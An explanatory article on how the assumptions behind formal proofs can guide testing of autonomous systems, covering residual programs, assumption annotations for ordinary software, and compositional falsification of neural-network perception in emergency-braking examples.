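# Using the assumptions of formal verification to decide what to test in autonomous systems

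## What a proof about an autonomous system says, and why testing is still needed

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a system meets a precise requirement. Researchers apply it to autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and inspection drones, which sense their surroundings, decide and act without a person choosing each action. The proof is about a mathematical description of the machine, and it assumes conditions that may not hold once the machine is on a road or in the air. Engineers therefore still have to test even when they have a proof. The proof can help them choose the tests, because anything it doesn't cover or only assumes remains in doubt.

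An autonomous system works in a cycle called a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into a decision, and brakes or motors carry it out. The action changes the surroundings or the machine's place in them, which affects the next measurement. This cycle makes checking hard because a failure usually develops over a series of events. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, attributes many failures to broken operating assumptions or to series of decisions that were each plausible on their own.

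Many of these machines contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) contrasts such components with software built on explicit logical rules, which an engineer can inspect and verify more easily. A network that detects obstacles in camera images has no such rules to inspect.

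In an invented example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s². A car braking at a constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so this car needs v²/16 metres. A camera with a neural network can report the obstacle from 60 m away. A simple backup that does not use the network starts braking 20 m from the obstacle. If we ignore reaction time, the car stops in time when v²/16 is no more than its distance from the obstacle when it starts braking.

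The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In this example, it is that the car never hits the obstacle. The model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about. Here, it consists of the braking equation and the two ranges.

### Proving, testing, falsifying and monitoring

A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical parts. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) treat such a system and its surroundings as a function f. The function takes a sequence of disturbances d, such as sensor noise and the moves of other road users, and returns the resulting sequence of states. A proof establishes that f(d) satisfies the specification ψ for every d.

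Two common ways to get a proof are model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, a program examines every state of a formal description. In theorem proving, a person and a program together build a logical derivation, which can cover infinitely many states. Luckcuck cites a theorem-proving study by Mitsch and colleagues on a ground rover that has to keep its distance from stationary and moving obstacles. The tool carried out 85% of the proof steps by itself.

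Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on some values of d and checking each outcome. Even a low-fidelity simulation can be useful. Luckcuck also mentions a robot whose field test revealed 33 bugs, all but one of which could be reproduced in such a simulation. But a passed test doesn't show that the system will behave correctly for other values of d. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Many passed tests can support a statistical claim that failures are rare, but the number of tests needed rises steeply with the reliability claimed.

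Falsification is an automated search, guided by a score, for a single d for which f(d) violates ψ. For collisions, Corso and colleagues name miss distance, the closest distance between the two parties, as a common score. For specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, the usual score is the robustness of a run, which is well above zero when the run satisfies the specification by a wide margin and below zero when the run violates it. The search program varies the disturbances to lower the score until it finds a counterexample or reaches a preset limit. A single counterexample refutes the claim that every d is safe. If the search finds none, we can be somewhat more confident in the claim, but it remains unproven.

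A runtime monitor is software that checks whether an assumption still holds while the system is operating. In Luckcuck's example, a model checker shows at design time that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance in a formal description of traffic. On the road, a monitor compares the actual traffic with that description, and if another vehicle is closer than it should be, the car enters a safe-stop mode. A monitor covers only the current run, and its alarm helps only while a safe fallback still exists.

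Cleaveland (2017), in *Formal Methods Meets Testing*, summarizes the relation between proof and testing as "prove if you can, test if you cannot". He regards testing as approximate verification against the same formal specification. In one of his examples, a car's cruise control must remain inactive at speeds below 30. Engineers turn this rule into a small monitoring block, attach it to the design, and check whether any sequence of inputs can make the block's output false. A proof would show that no such sequence exists. If the design has too many states for the proof tool to handle, a test generator searches for such a sequence instead.

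Cleaveland pointed to successful proofs, including those for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the shuttle at Roissy airport in Paris, but judged that success could not yet be expected, because proofs are laborious and nobody can estimate the effort in advance. Learned components are even harder to verify. Corso and colleagues note that tools can verify properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still list scale among the open problems for systems that learn their behaviour.

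Perception is even harder to model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies the fundamental challenge as an accurate mathematical description of camera and lidar data and of the software that interprets them. The braking equation fits on one line, but nobody has a comparable equation for all the images that an obstacle at 60 m might produce. An average accuracy figure for the camera would not be an adequate substitute, because the size of the perception error often depends on the system's state.

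The literature roughly reflects this difficulty. Of the 181 papers on robots that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 31 applied a formal method to a learned component. We cannot tell from this count how many of the other 150 papers covered a robot with a neural network that the formal work left out.

### From the model to the real system

A successful proof holds for the model. Applying it to the real system requires a further step, because of what Luckcuck calls the reality gap, the difference between design-time models and the world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express this step compactly in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. Let w be the real system, e its operating environment, m the model, and x the artifacts that the designers used beforehand, such as training data and calibration logs.

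An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, which a theorem prover or a similar tool can establish without reference to any particular machine. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e: a claim about the world that observation could refute. An assumption A is a condition on all four, the combination u = (w, e, m, x). With ⊨ for "satisfies", the relationship is

((m, x) ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ ((w, e) ⊨ G).

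If the model has the abstract guarantee and assumption A links the model to the world, then the real system has the operational guarantee. In the example, w is the actual car, e is today's road and weather, m is the braking equation with its two ranges, and x includes the images the network was trained on. One part of A is that the real brakes achieve 8 m/s² on this road. If they do not, the equation is still correct as a statement about m.

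Some assumptions involve all four elements at once. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", which means that the observations the real system gathers in its environment follow the same statistical pattern as the data the designers used to train and calibrate the model. If a monitor's error rates depend on that pattern, they are no longer guaranteed when the pattern changes.

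Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be both satisfiable and falsifiable. An unsatisfiable assumption makes the formula true but useless, because the guarantee never applies to a real system. Testers have nothing to check if the assumption is unfalsifiable. Li and colleagues left statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because no observation could count against them.

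### Where a failure has to come from

In practice, A is a list of separate assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, all of which must hold. The argument for using them to decide what to test is as follows.

1. The model, with its artifacts, has the abstract guarantee.
2. If the model has the abstract guarantee and A₁, …, Aₙ all hold, the real system has the operational guarantee.
3. The real system violates the operational guarantee.
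4. Therefore at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

This is the contrapositive of the transfer formula, with a sound proof securing step 1. A test of what the proof covers can fail only if some assumption is false, while a failure elsewhere may have any cause. Tests should therefore target the assumptions and whatever the proof did not cover. The term "residual behaviours" includes both. It means behaviours with no unconditional proof, because nobody analysed them, the attempt to prove them failed, or the proof depends on an assumption that nobody has confirmed.

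A car still needs road tests in situations that the proof covers, because conditions on a real road can break the proof's assumptions. The proof makes a test redundant only if the test simulates the model m itself on cases already proved, since the outcome is known. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a spacecraft that has to grasp a piece of debris with a robotic arm. The team formalised 20 requirements, verified the system with a proof tool and runtime monitors, and ran it both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

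Conformance is agreement between what a model allows and what the real system is observed to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* bases its testing programme on conformance. Verification identifies constraints whose boundaries need to be checked in the real world, and any violations observed there show which assumptions do not match the physics.

Even when the inference is sound, step 4 does not identify which assumption was false, so the failure still has to be diagnosed. A false assumption also does not always cause a failure. For example, a vehicle with weak brakes can stay safe at low speed. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, want to use broken assumptions as a warning of danger, so they have to add a separate condition that a violation would probably lead to a failure.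 Their example is a system verified only for zero measurement noise. On a real machine, a monitor of that assumption would sound the alarm almost all the time and predict very little. A test of the same assumption would be just as uninformative, which is a reason to prove the guarantee under the mildest assumptions possible.

There is still little evidence that dividing the work between proof and testing is worthwhile. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework in which engineers prove some properties of a system's components, test others, and combine the results. On two example systems, it gave a stronger verification result for the same testing budget. The comparison depended on "reasonable assumptions", so the gain may not hold if those assumptions are wrong.

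### The four premises

The argument is valid, and its worth depends on four things that a proof tool cannot settle by itself.

One is that the proof is sound. Ruchkin and colleagues define a verification result so that "true" appears only when the method has guaranteed the property. Every other outcome counts as "false", whether it is a counterexample, too much uncertainty or an expired time limit. The methods they have in mind err on the side of caution by considering at least every behaviour the model allows. If a tool can return "true" for a model that violates the property, step 1 does not hold, and a failure no longer implies that an assumption was violated.

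The list of assumptions must also be complete. Step 2 relies on this without stating it, since the implication holds only if the list closes the whole gap between m and w. Completeness is probably the hardest premise to secure, because nothing in a finished proof reveals a condition that nobody wrote down. Luckcuck remarks that verification of a decision-making program assumes that the sensors are correct, and Li and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed often underspecified conditions on sensing, perception and neural networks. If every listed assumption holds and the car still hits the obstacle, the list was incomplete, and tests aimed only at the list would have missed the cause.

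The specification also has to describe what people want. Cleaveland reports a pilot study on a production controller for a car's body electronics, whose requirements document translated into 42 rules. His group generated tests from the design and searched the results for regularities. This recovered 97% of the known requirements and found two that were missing from the document, although the code was correct. A proof that the controller met the documented requirements would not have covered those two. For autonomous systems, a property can be hard even to define, and Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example.

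Finally, someone has to identify the residual behaviours correctly. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the space of starting states and model parameters into boxes and verify each box separately. The proof holds in the boxes that pass, and the rest are an obvious place to start testing. Some of the rest will be safe, since a box can fail the check because time ran out. The real system may also drift into situations outside the grid. Farrell and colleagues warn that machines come to operate in settings that their designers did not foresee, which can invalidate earlier results. Marking an unproved behaviour as proved is a worse mistake than putting a safe one on the test list, because the unproved behaviour then goes untested, while testing the safe one only wastes some test time.

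## Testing only what a verifier left unproved: how it works for ordinary software

For ordinary software, a tool can automatically identify most of the behaviours that a verifier left unproved. A program consists of separate statements and branches, so the verifier can record beside each requirement whether it found a proof and what the proof assumed. A test generator can then use this record to skip executions that the proof already covers.

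The requirements usually take the form of assertions, conditions that must be true whenever execution reaches a certain line. In 2015 Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim, in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, used a short program called SUM, which adds the whole numbers from 1 to x:

```
0   s := 0
1   if x <= 0
2       assert s >= 0
    else
3       i := 1
4       while i <= x
5           s := s + i
6           i := i + 1
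7       assert s > 0
```

Both assertions always hold if integers are unlimited, but the assertion on line 7 can fail with 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. The sum, x(x + 1)/2, first exceeds that limit at x = 65,536. If the arithmetic wraps around, as it does on most processors, s is negative for every x from there to 92,681. At x = 92,682, s wraps around again to 55,607, and the assertion passes although the sum is wrong.

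### Three ways to stay unverified

Sometimes a property is left unproved because the verifier never examined it. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) gives the example of HAVOC, a tool that relies on the programmer's description of which data a method changes but doesn't check that description. In other cases the verifier tries to prove the property and fails, perhaps because it runs out of time or cannot handle the arithmetic.

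A proof can also succeed under an unsound assumption, one that is false for some executions. The checker Spec# ignores arithmetic overflow. Clousot, a checker for Microsoft's .NET platform, assumes that the arguments of a method never refer to the same object. ESC/Java checks the code after a loop as though the loop ran at most once, so it would check line 7 of SUM only for x = 1. The designers accept these compromises to make the tools faster and reduce false alarms.

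The checker reports success after such a proof, so a checker that ignores overflow would report no problem in SUM. A programmer who knows the tool makes such assumptions, but not where it makes them, has to test the whole program as if nobody had checked it.

### Writing the assumptions into the program

Christakis and colleagues address this by having the checker write each assumption into the program at the line where the assumption is made. The statement `assumed P as a` records that the checker assumed condition P and names that assumption a. When the checker proves an assertion, it attaches a list of the assumptions it used. An assertion is fully verified if at least one of its lists is empty, and partially verified if all its lists contain assumptions. An assertion with no list is unverified.

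For SUM, a checker that ignores overflow would work as follows.

1. Before line 5 it records the assumption a₁, that s + i stays within range. Before line 6 it records a₂, the same for i + 1.
2. It marks the assertion on line 2 as fully verified, since s is still 0 there and no addition has taken place.
3. It marks the assertion on line 7 as verified under a₁ and a₂.
4. A second program turns a₁ and a₂ into true-or-false variables, which start as true and which the running program updates at the lines where the checker made the assumptions.
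5. The same program replaces the assertion on line 7 with the weaker check (a₁ ∧ a₂) ∨ (s > 0).

The new check fails only when an assumption is false and the assertion is violated. At x = 10 both assumptions hold, so the verifier's proof already covers this case. At x = 65,536 the last addition overflows, which makes a₁ false and s negative, so the check fails. At x = 92,682 a₁ has also become false, but s is positive again. The assertion is too weak to detect this wrong sum, so the check passes.

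Several checkers can contribute. Let P be the asserted condition and V the set of lists attached to it, where each list A contains the assumptions of one proof. What remains to be shown is

(⋁_{A∈V} ⋀_{a∈A} a) ∨ P.

In words, either all the assumptions of at least one proof hold, or P holds anyway. If a proof has no assumptions, the left side is true and the assertion needs no further work. A checker that specialises in overflow could therefore finish another tool's proof by showing only that a₁ and a₂ hold.

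Under the 2012 definition, each evaluation of an assumption in a loop replaces the previous value. When SUM runs with x = 65,537, the addition overflows on the second-to-last pass, and the last pass adds a positive number to a negative one without overflowing. That makes a₁ true again, so the check on line 7 passes even though s is negative. A later version of the method combines each new value with the old one using "and", so an assumption that has failed once stays false.

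The annotations also help the test generator find errors. Christakis and colleagues used Pex, which generates tests by dynamic symbolic execution. It runs the program on some input, collects the conditions that decided each branch, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that would take a different branch. An overflow does not normally create a branch, so Pex would not specifically search for one without the recorded assumption, which adds that branch.

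One example is a method that gives two numbers opposite signs and multiplies them, so the product should be negative. The method fails if a multiplication overflows or if both arguments are the same object. Clousot found neither error, and Pex alone found only the shared-object error. With the assumptions written into the program, Pex found both. In another example, evaluating a teacher must not change the evaluations of that teacher's student, which fails for a teaching assistant who is their own teacher. Neither tool found this error on its own, but Pex found it once the assumption was explicit.

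To measure how many tests this approach avoids, Christakis and colleagues wrote a list class of about 270 lines and gave themselves two hours to verify it with Dafny, a program verifier. They left the proofs of three methods unfinished. Testing only what remained unproved required 66% fewer tests than Pex generated for the whole class. With a variant of Dafny that ignored overflow, the reduction was 58%, because one more method needed testing. The results cover a single small class, and most of the reduction came from skipping methods that Dafny had proved completely.

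### Steering the search away from proved executions

Methods in industrial code are rarely fully proved, and for a partially verified method the 2012 check often runs too late to save much work. Assertions tend to come near the end of a method, so the test has almost finished by the time the program evaluates the assumptions. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2016) moves the information about those assumptions to earlier lines.

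The example is a bank method called Deposit. It sends amounts of zero or less, or above 50,000, to a review routine. It adds any other amount to the balance and, if the new balance exceeds 10,000, calls a routine that suggests an investment. An assertion at the end checks that the balance has not fallen. The method itself has six paths for a test generator to explore, counting the two outcomes of the assertion, and the routines add their own. If both routines are correct, only one path fails, the one where an ordinary deposit makes a very large balance overflow.

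The instrumentation, meaning the extra statements that steer the test generator, comes from a three-step analysis.

1. The tool reduces the program to a skeleton that contains only the assumption variables and the assertions that are not fully verified. It replaces every ordinary condition with an arbitrary choice.
2. It works backwards from the assertions to calculate, for each line, a condition under which everything still to come has already been proved.
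3. It inserts the opposite of that condition into the real program as a constraint. A test that violates the constraint stops there, and the solver must satisfy the constraint in later tests that follow the same path to that line.

In Deposit, let a be the assumption that the addition does not overflow. The review branch has no addition, so a stays true and every test there stops before the review routine. On the other branch, a test continues only if the addition overflows. Only one test runs to the end, and it fails.

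The skeleton allows every execution of the real program and some impossible ones. Pruning therefore cannot remove a failing execution as long as the annotations are correct, but the tool sometimes keeps tests it could have dropped. For example, tests of SUM with x ≤ 0 stop as soon as they enter their branch, but tests with positive x go through the whole loop. The skeleton contains no values for s or x, so the tool cannot rule out an overflow for positive x until the loop has ended.

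A second kind of instrumentation prioritizes inputs that break the assumptions behind every remaining assertion, because these are more likely to expose a failure, and postpones the others. This matters when testing has to stop before the search is complete.

Christakis and colleagues tried the approach on 101 C# methods from nine open-source projects and a collection of programming tasks. In the table, a test is redundant if every assertion it reaches has already been proved for that execution. The times are for the 72 methods for which every configuration produced the same number of non-redundant tests.

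| Configuration | Failing tests | Other useful tests | Redundant tests | Testing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification results | 142 | 193 | 302 | 193 |
| Assumptions recorded only | 145 | 191 | 301 | 210 |
| With pruning | 146 | 192 | 177 | 102 |
| With prioritising | 152 | 205 | 300 | 180 |
| With both | 150 | 210 | 175 | 100 |

Recording the assumptions saved nothing by itself. Pruning removed about two-fifths of the redundant tests and roughly halved the testing time, without reducing the number of useful tests. Adding the priorities produced a few more useful tests.

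The times exclude the static analysis, which took 1.9 seconds per method on average. At that rate, analysing 72 methods would take about 137 seconds, more than the 93 seconds saved over running Pex on the original code. The approach saves time only for a team that runs the static analysis anyway, which is the situation Christakis and colleagues had in mind.

It also made some methods slower to test. The added constraints can be hard to solve, and the solver reached its time limit 24 times with both kinds of instrumentation, compared with 11 times when only the assumptions were recorded. For some methods, Pex even generated more tests, because the pruning led it to executions that were easier to reach. A failing test does not always reveal a bug, because Pex tests each method in isolation and may choose arguments that the rest of the program would never pass.

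Explicit assumptions cover only the compromises someone has identified. Christakis and colleagues had to compile a list of Clousot's compromises from publications, experiments and discussions with its designers. Their tool chain still lacked a few, such as those about code outside .NET's control. Mistakes in the checker itself are a separate problem, and an earlier version of their paper reports three in Clousot.

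### Cutting out a residual program

Another approach removes the proved paths and gives the test generator the rest. It relies on conditional model checking, in which a verifier that cannot finish still reports what it has proved. The report, called a condition, is an automaton that follows the program step by step and enters a safe state once the verifier has proved every possible continuation. Czech and colleagues use the condition to build a residual program, which contains the unproved part and is an ordinary program that existing test tools can run.

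Suppose a verifier finishes the x ≤ 0 branch of SUM, then runs out of time in the other branch after unrolling the loop once. The condition enters its safe state at line 2 and describes the rest of the program in detail. Czech and colleagues offer two ways to build a residual program from this condition.

One way to build the residual program is to run the original program and the condition in parallel. Each location in the new program is a pair of a line of SUM and a state of the condition. The tool copies a statement when both the program and the condition allow it, and stops when the condition reaches the safe state. For SUM, the residual program has no assertion on line 2, but it is slightly larger than the original because the condition had unrolled the loop, leaving an extra copy of the loop body in front of it. Czech and colleagues prove that the residual program is safe exactly when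 the original is, provided the condition is correct.

The other is slicing, in which the tool lists the assertions that the condition leaves unproved, here only the one on line 7, and deletes every statement that cannot affect them. This removes the assertion on line 2 and leaves the loop unchanged. If the slice is safe, so is the original program. A failure in the slice might not occur in the original, however, so an engineer should repeat the failing test on the original program.

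Czech and colleagues compared these constructions, and a combination of the two, on seven small programs. They used CPAchecker as the verifier and KLEE, another tool based on symbolic execution, as the test generator. All the times with testing include the earlier partial verification. The columns for residual programs give the best result from the three constructions in each case. A user couldn't count on matching these results, because nobody knows in advance which construction will do best.

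| Program | Complete verification (s) | Partial verification, then testing everything (s) | Partial verification, then testing the fastest residual program (s) | Tests for everything | Fewest tests for a residual program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN/SIGN | not proved | 2.8 | 3.15 | 3 | 2 |
| SUM | 3.66 | 4.54 | 4.68 | 2 | 1 |
| search | 7.55 | 5.51 | 5.29 | 14 | 8 |
| sort | 16.28 | 11.88 | 12.32 | 19 | 14 |
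| get_tag | 9.71 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 16 | 6 |
| mim7to8 | 21.58 | 20.8 | 17.07 | 48 | 28 |
| esc_uri | 72.07 | 50.56 | 51.35 | 29 | 26 |

Even with this advantage, residual programs were slower than testing everything for four of the seven programs. Czech and colleagues do not regard this as a general weakness of the method, noting that constructing a residual program still takes significant time and that KLEE performs well even on much larger programs. The number of tests fell in every row, but it also depends on how the residual program is constructed. Running program and condition in parallel raised the number for esc_uri from 29 to 51 because it duplicated parts of the program.

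Complete verification of SUM took only 3.66 seconds, less than any combination with testing, but CPAchecker assumed in these experiments that no overflow would occur. After a complete proof, the condition consists of a starting state and the safe state. The residual program would therefore stop after its first statement, and no test of it could reveal the failure at x = 65,536. Czech and colleagues mention that KLEE found the overflow errors when the program it received still contained them. Their theorem is still correct because it applies only when every path that enters the safe state is safe, and the condition for SUM does not meet that requirement on a machine with 32-bit integers.

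Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues (2018), in *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, address this by letting a condition include assumptions. Their tool, a "reducer", cuts off a path only if the verifier proved it without assumptions. If the verifier records that it ignored overflow, the whole branch for positive x stays in the residual program. This is safe, but the residual program then keeps many runs that don't overflow, which the annotations of Christakis and colleagues would mark as already proved.

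Beyer and colleagues also state what any correct reducer must do. Let E be the set of executions of the original program, K the subset that the condition covers, and R the executions of the residual program. Then

E \ K ⊆ R ⊆ E.

The residual program must keep every execution that the condition does not cover, and it must not add new ones. A reducer that returns the original program unchanged satisfies this rule, so a correct reducer does not necessarily save any work.

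Because the output is ordinary C code, an engineer can pass it to a second verifier or a test generator without modifying either tool. Beyer and colleagues ran a first verifier for up to 100 seconds and passed the remaining work to another tool. On 820 verification tasks, the verifier Ultimate Automizer solved 238 alone and 789 in combination with the first verifier. On 480 programs with a known error, the random test generator AFL-fuzz found 96 errors alone and 479 in combination.

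We can infer little about an average program from these figures, because Beyer and colleagues selected tasks that at least one tool could not solve alone but the corresponding combination could. The first verifier also solved many of these tasks before the second tool was needed. Their comparison with a second tool that receives the original program is a better test of the reducer, and the times in that comparison were often similar. Some tasks could be solved only with the residual program, while others timed out because the residual program was so large.

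### Passing on test goals

*Conditional Testing* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2019) applies the same idea to test generators that run in sequence. Each generator passes on a list of test goals already reached, such as "execution has entered this branch". In the paper's example, a program treats the input 161 differently from all other inputs. A random generator quickly covers the common branch but will probably never choose 161. The reducer then blocks the common branch, and a slower tool based on symbolic execution looks for an input that reaches the 161 branch.

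A verifier can replace the slower tool. Beyer and Lemberger insert a call to an error function at each remaining goal and use the verifier to try to prove that no execution can reach such a call. Any counterexample it finds provides a test that reaches one of the goals.

The experiments used 1,720 benchmark programs. On ten selected programs with complicated branching, sharing information raised branch coverage by 1 to 5 percentage points. On another ten selected programs, adding a verifier raised coverage from about 6% to about 62%, but all ten were variants of the same program. Neither selection shows how much a typical program would gain.

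A covered branch is also much weaker evidence than a proved one. In SUM, the inputs x = 0 and x = 10 cover every branch, including entering and leaving the loop. A conditional tester would then have no goals left and would miss the overflow. Conditional testing prevents two generators from repeating each other's work, but it does not identify residual behaviours.

### Why a neural network has no residual program

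All these methods depend on structure that programmers put into the code. They write branches to separate cases they want to treat differently, and assertions to specify what should be true at a given point. A learned component has neither. The code that runs a typical neural network multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, executing the same statements for every image.

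Many networks use the function max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Treating each use as a branch would give a network with 1,000 such units up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of branches, none of which stands for "pedestrian" or "wet road". Even if a verifier proved some combinations safe, a tester would learn little about which road situations remained unproved. Slicing does not help either, because almost every weight can affect every output. Czech and colleagues had the same problem on a tiny scale in EVEN/SIGN, where slicing could delete nothing because every statement influenced the unproved assertion.

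The missing assertion is a deeper problem. In the braking example, an engineer could write an assumption at the line where the software receives the camera's result, stating that the network reports any obstacle within 60 m. But no variable in the program represents the actual obstacle on the road. A constraint solver can find x = 65,536 because overflow is an arithmetic condition on x. To find an image that breaks the camera assumption, it would need the missing mathematical description of how an obstacle appears in camera images.

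## Finding the situations in which the learned component can change the outcome

An engineer who has no mathematical description of camera images can still work out when the camera matters by replacing the network with an abstraction, a simpler stand-in that is easy to analyse. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, analysed a braking system with a stand-in that classifies every image correctly, then with one that classifies every image incorrectly. In situations where the car is safe with the perfect classifier but crashes with the always-wrong one, the outcome depends on the network. They call these situations the region of uncertainty and look for the network's errors only there.

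### The region in the braking example

In the invented braking example, an always-wrong network never reports the obstacle, so the car relies on the backup, which brakes 20 m from the obstacle. The car stops in time if its stopping distance, v²/16, is at most 20 m, so its maximum safe speed is √320, or 17.9 m/s (64 km/h). A perfect network reports the obstacle at 60 m, which raises the maximum safe speed to √960, or 31.0 m/s (112 km/h).

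The region of uncertainty lies between these two speeds. Below 17.9 m/s the backup stops the car even if the network misses the obstacle completely. Above 31.0 m/s the car hits the obstacle even if the network reports it at 60 m, so training a better network for the same camera would not help. The engineers would have to limit the speed, fit stronger brakes, or use a camera with a longer range. If they spread their tests of the network evenly from 0 to 40 m/s, about two-thirds of the tests would fall outside the region.

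The region also depends on the car's distance from the obstacle, d metres, when the obstacle comes into view, perhaps from behind a parked lorry. The lower limit is √(16 · min(d, 20)) and the upper limit is √(16 · min(d, 60)). For an obstacle that appears at 40 m, the region runs from 17.9 to 25.3 m/s. For one that appears at 15 m, both limits are 15.5 m/s and the region is empty, because the backup starts braking as soon as the network could. All these limits fall if the real brakes deliver less than 8 m/s².

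### From speeds and distances to images

Dreossi and colleagues call their method compositional falsification because it searches for a violation by analysing the network and the rest of the system separately. It has five steps.

1. Find U⁺, the set of starting situations in which the system meets its specification with a perfect classifier.
2. Find U⁻, the same set for an always-wrong classifier.
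3. Subtract one from the other to get the region of uncertainty, U⁺ \ U⁻.
4. Work out which images the network would see in that region and search them for errors.
5. Replay each error in a simulation of the whole system with the actual network. If the specification fails, the search has found a counterexample. If the error turns out to be harmless, update the region and continue until time runs out.

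Step 4 is the hard step because a 1000 × 600 pixel colour picture can take 256^1,800,000 different values. Dreossi and colleagues search a much smaller space. They start from a scene of a desert road with one car and describe each variation by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A picture generator turns these three numbers into an image. The distance number connects the images to the region of uncertainty. A car 40 m away has the value 0.2, so if the region contains a situation with a car at 40 m, they search pictures with that value. A person had to define this connection, although a simulator that renders its own images could supply it.

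The search then needs to cover the cube of triples evenly with few samples. Random points leave clumps and gaps, so Dreossi and colleagues used low-discrepancy sequences, which are more even. Each coordinate in a Halton sequence is the sample number written in a prime base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. In base 2 this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and so on, and each new point lands in a gap. A lattice sequence of m points places the i-th at (i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}), where α₁ and α₂ are irrational and the braces denote the fractional part.

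The tool labels the samples with the real network, then interpolates between them to build a simple approximation of the network over the cube. It compares the approximation with the network on new samples and adds points until the two disagree rarely enough. Unlike a list of misclassified pictures, the approximation shows where errors cluster.

### The emergency braking experiments

Dreossi and colleagues applied this search to AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers that other groups had trained on the general-purpose ImageNet collection. They took 1,000 lattice samples from the cube. The approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7% of 300 random test pictures and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet, which tended to miss those in the middle of the road. This suggested that AlexNet's training data had too few pictures of that kind. Lattice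 sampling also found an isolated error by Inception-v3 among pictures that it classified correctly.

The simulated car used radar for obstacles within 30 m and relied on the camera beyond that. It started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle, and the specification required it never to hit that vehicle. The region of uncertainty therefore contained only starting distances above 30 m. The replays with AlexNet gave the following results, where a negative robustness means a collision.

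| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Misclassified: dim, car mid-road | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Misclassified: dim, car mid-road | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | Misclassified: dim, car mid-road | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | Correctly classified: car moved to the right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Correctly classified: car moved to the left | 12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | Misclassified | 9.93 |
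| 24 | 35 | Misclassified | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | Misclassified | 7.67 |

Moving the other car sideways in the picture prevented the collision, so the network's error was the cause in those two cases. Three of the six errors were harmless even though they lay inside the region. At 25 mph, an error at 40 m led to a collision, but one at 45 m did not. A tester can use the region to find where an error could matter, but needs the replay to determine whether it does. The isolated error by Inception-v3 involved a car 4.88 m away, where the radar controlled the braking, so the error could not affect it. Someone testing the network by itself would have counted this error like any other.

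In another experiment, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for a cow. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 of 1,000 road pictures, and it classified 95% of the other 200 correctly. They then varied the cow's position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, sampling these variations with a Halton sequence and a regular grid. Both methods found a cluster of errors, and the Halton sequence also found an isolated one. Most of the misclassified pictures led to a collision when replayed. Dreossi and colleagues did not compare perfect and always-wrong networks in this experiment, so it is evidence for the image search but not for the region of uncertainty.

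These results do not measure how much testing the region saves, because the table lists selected cases and Dreossi and colleagues did not search the whole input space for comparison. The networks are also long out of date, so we can infer little about a current detector from their particular weaknesses.

### Errors worse than being always wrong

The method skips every situation in which the car is safe with the always-wrong network. That is justified only if no other pattern of answers is worse. That condition holds in the braking example, provided the car does not speed up again between reports. A report from the camera can only add braking, braking can only reduce the speed, and a slower car needs less room to stop. The car therefore reaches the 20 m mark no faster with a network that sometimes recognises the obstacle than with one that never does, so the backup can still stop it.

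A small design change can make the comparison of the two extremes unreliable. Suppose the backup switches off for half a second each time the camera reports an obstacle, so that two programs never control the brakes at once. At 16 m/s the car needs 16 m to stop. If the network misses the obstacle in every image, the backup brakes at 20 m and the car stops with 4 m to spare. But if the network detects the obstacle in a single image at 20 m and then loses it, the car travels 8 m before the backup takes over, which leaves only 12 m to stop. The car therefore collides at a speed that the comparison would have excluded from testing.

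The experiments with AlexNet would not have revealed such a problem, because each replay paired a starting speed and distance with one picture. A real camera takes many pictures during an approach, and a network can misclassify only some of them.

False alarms are a different problem because the specification in the example mentions only the obstacle ahead, so braking for a shadow never violates it. Suppose a second car follows 10 m behind at the same 15 m/s, with equally good brakes and a driver who needs one second to react. The second car travels 15 m before it starts to brake, so a false alarm in the first car causes a rear-end collision. An always-wrong network would raise a false alarm on every image of an empty road, so its car would brake constantly and never get up to speed. Occasional false alarms are more dangerous, and neither of the two extremes includes them.

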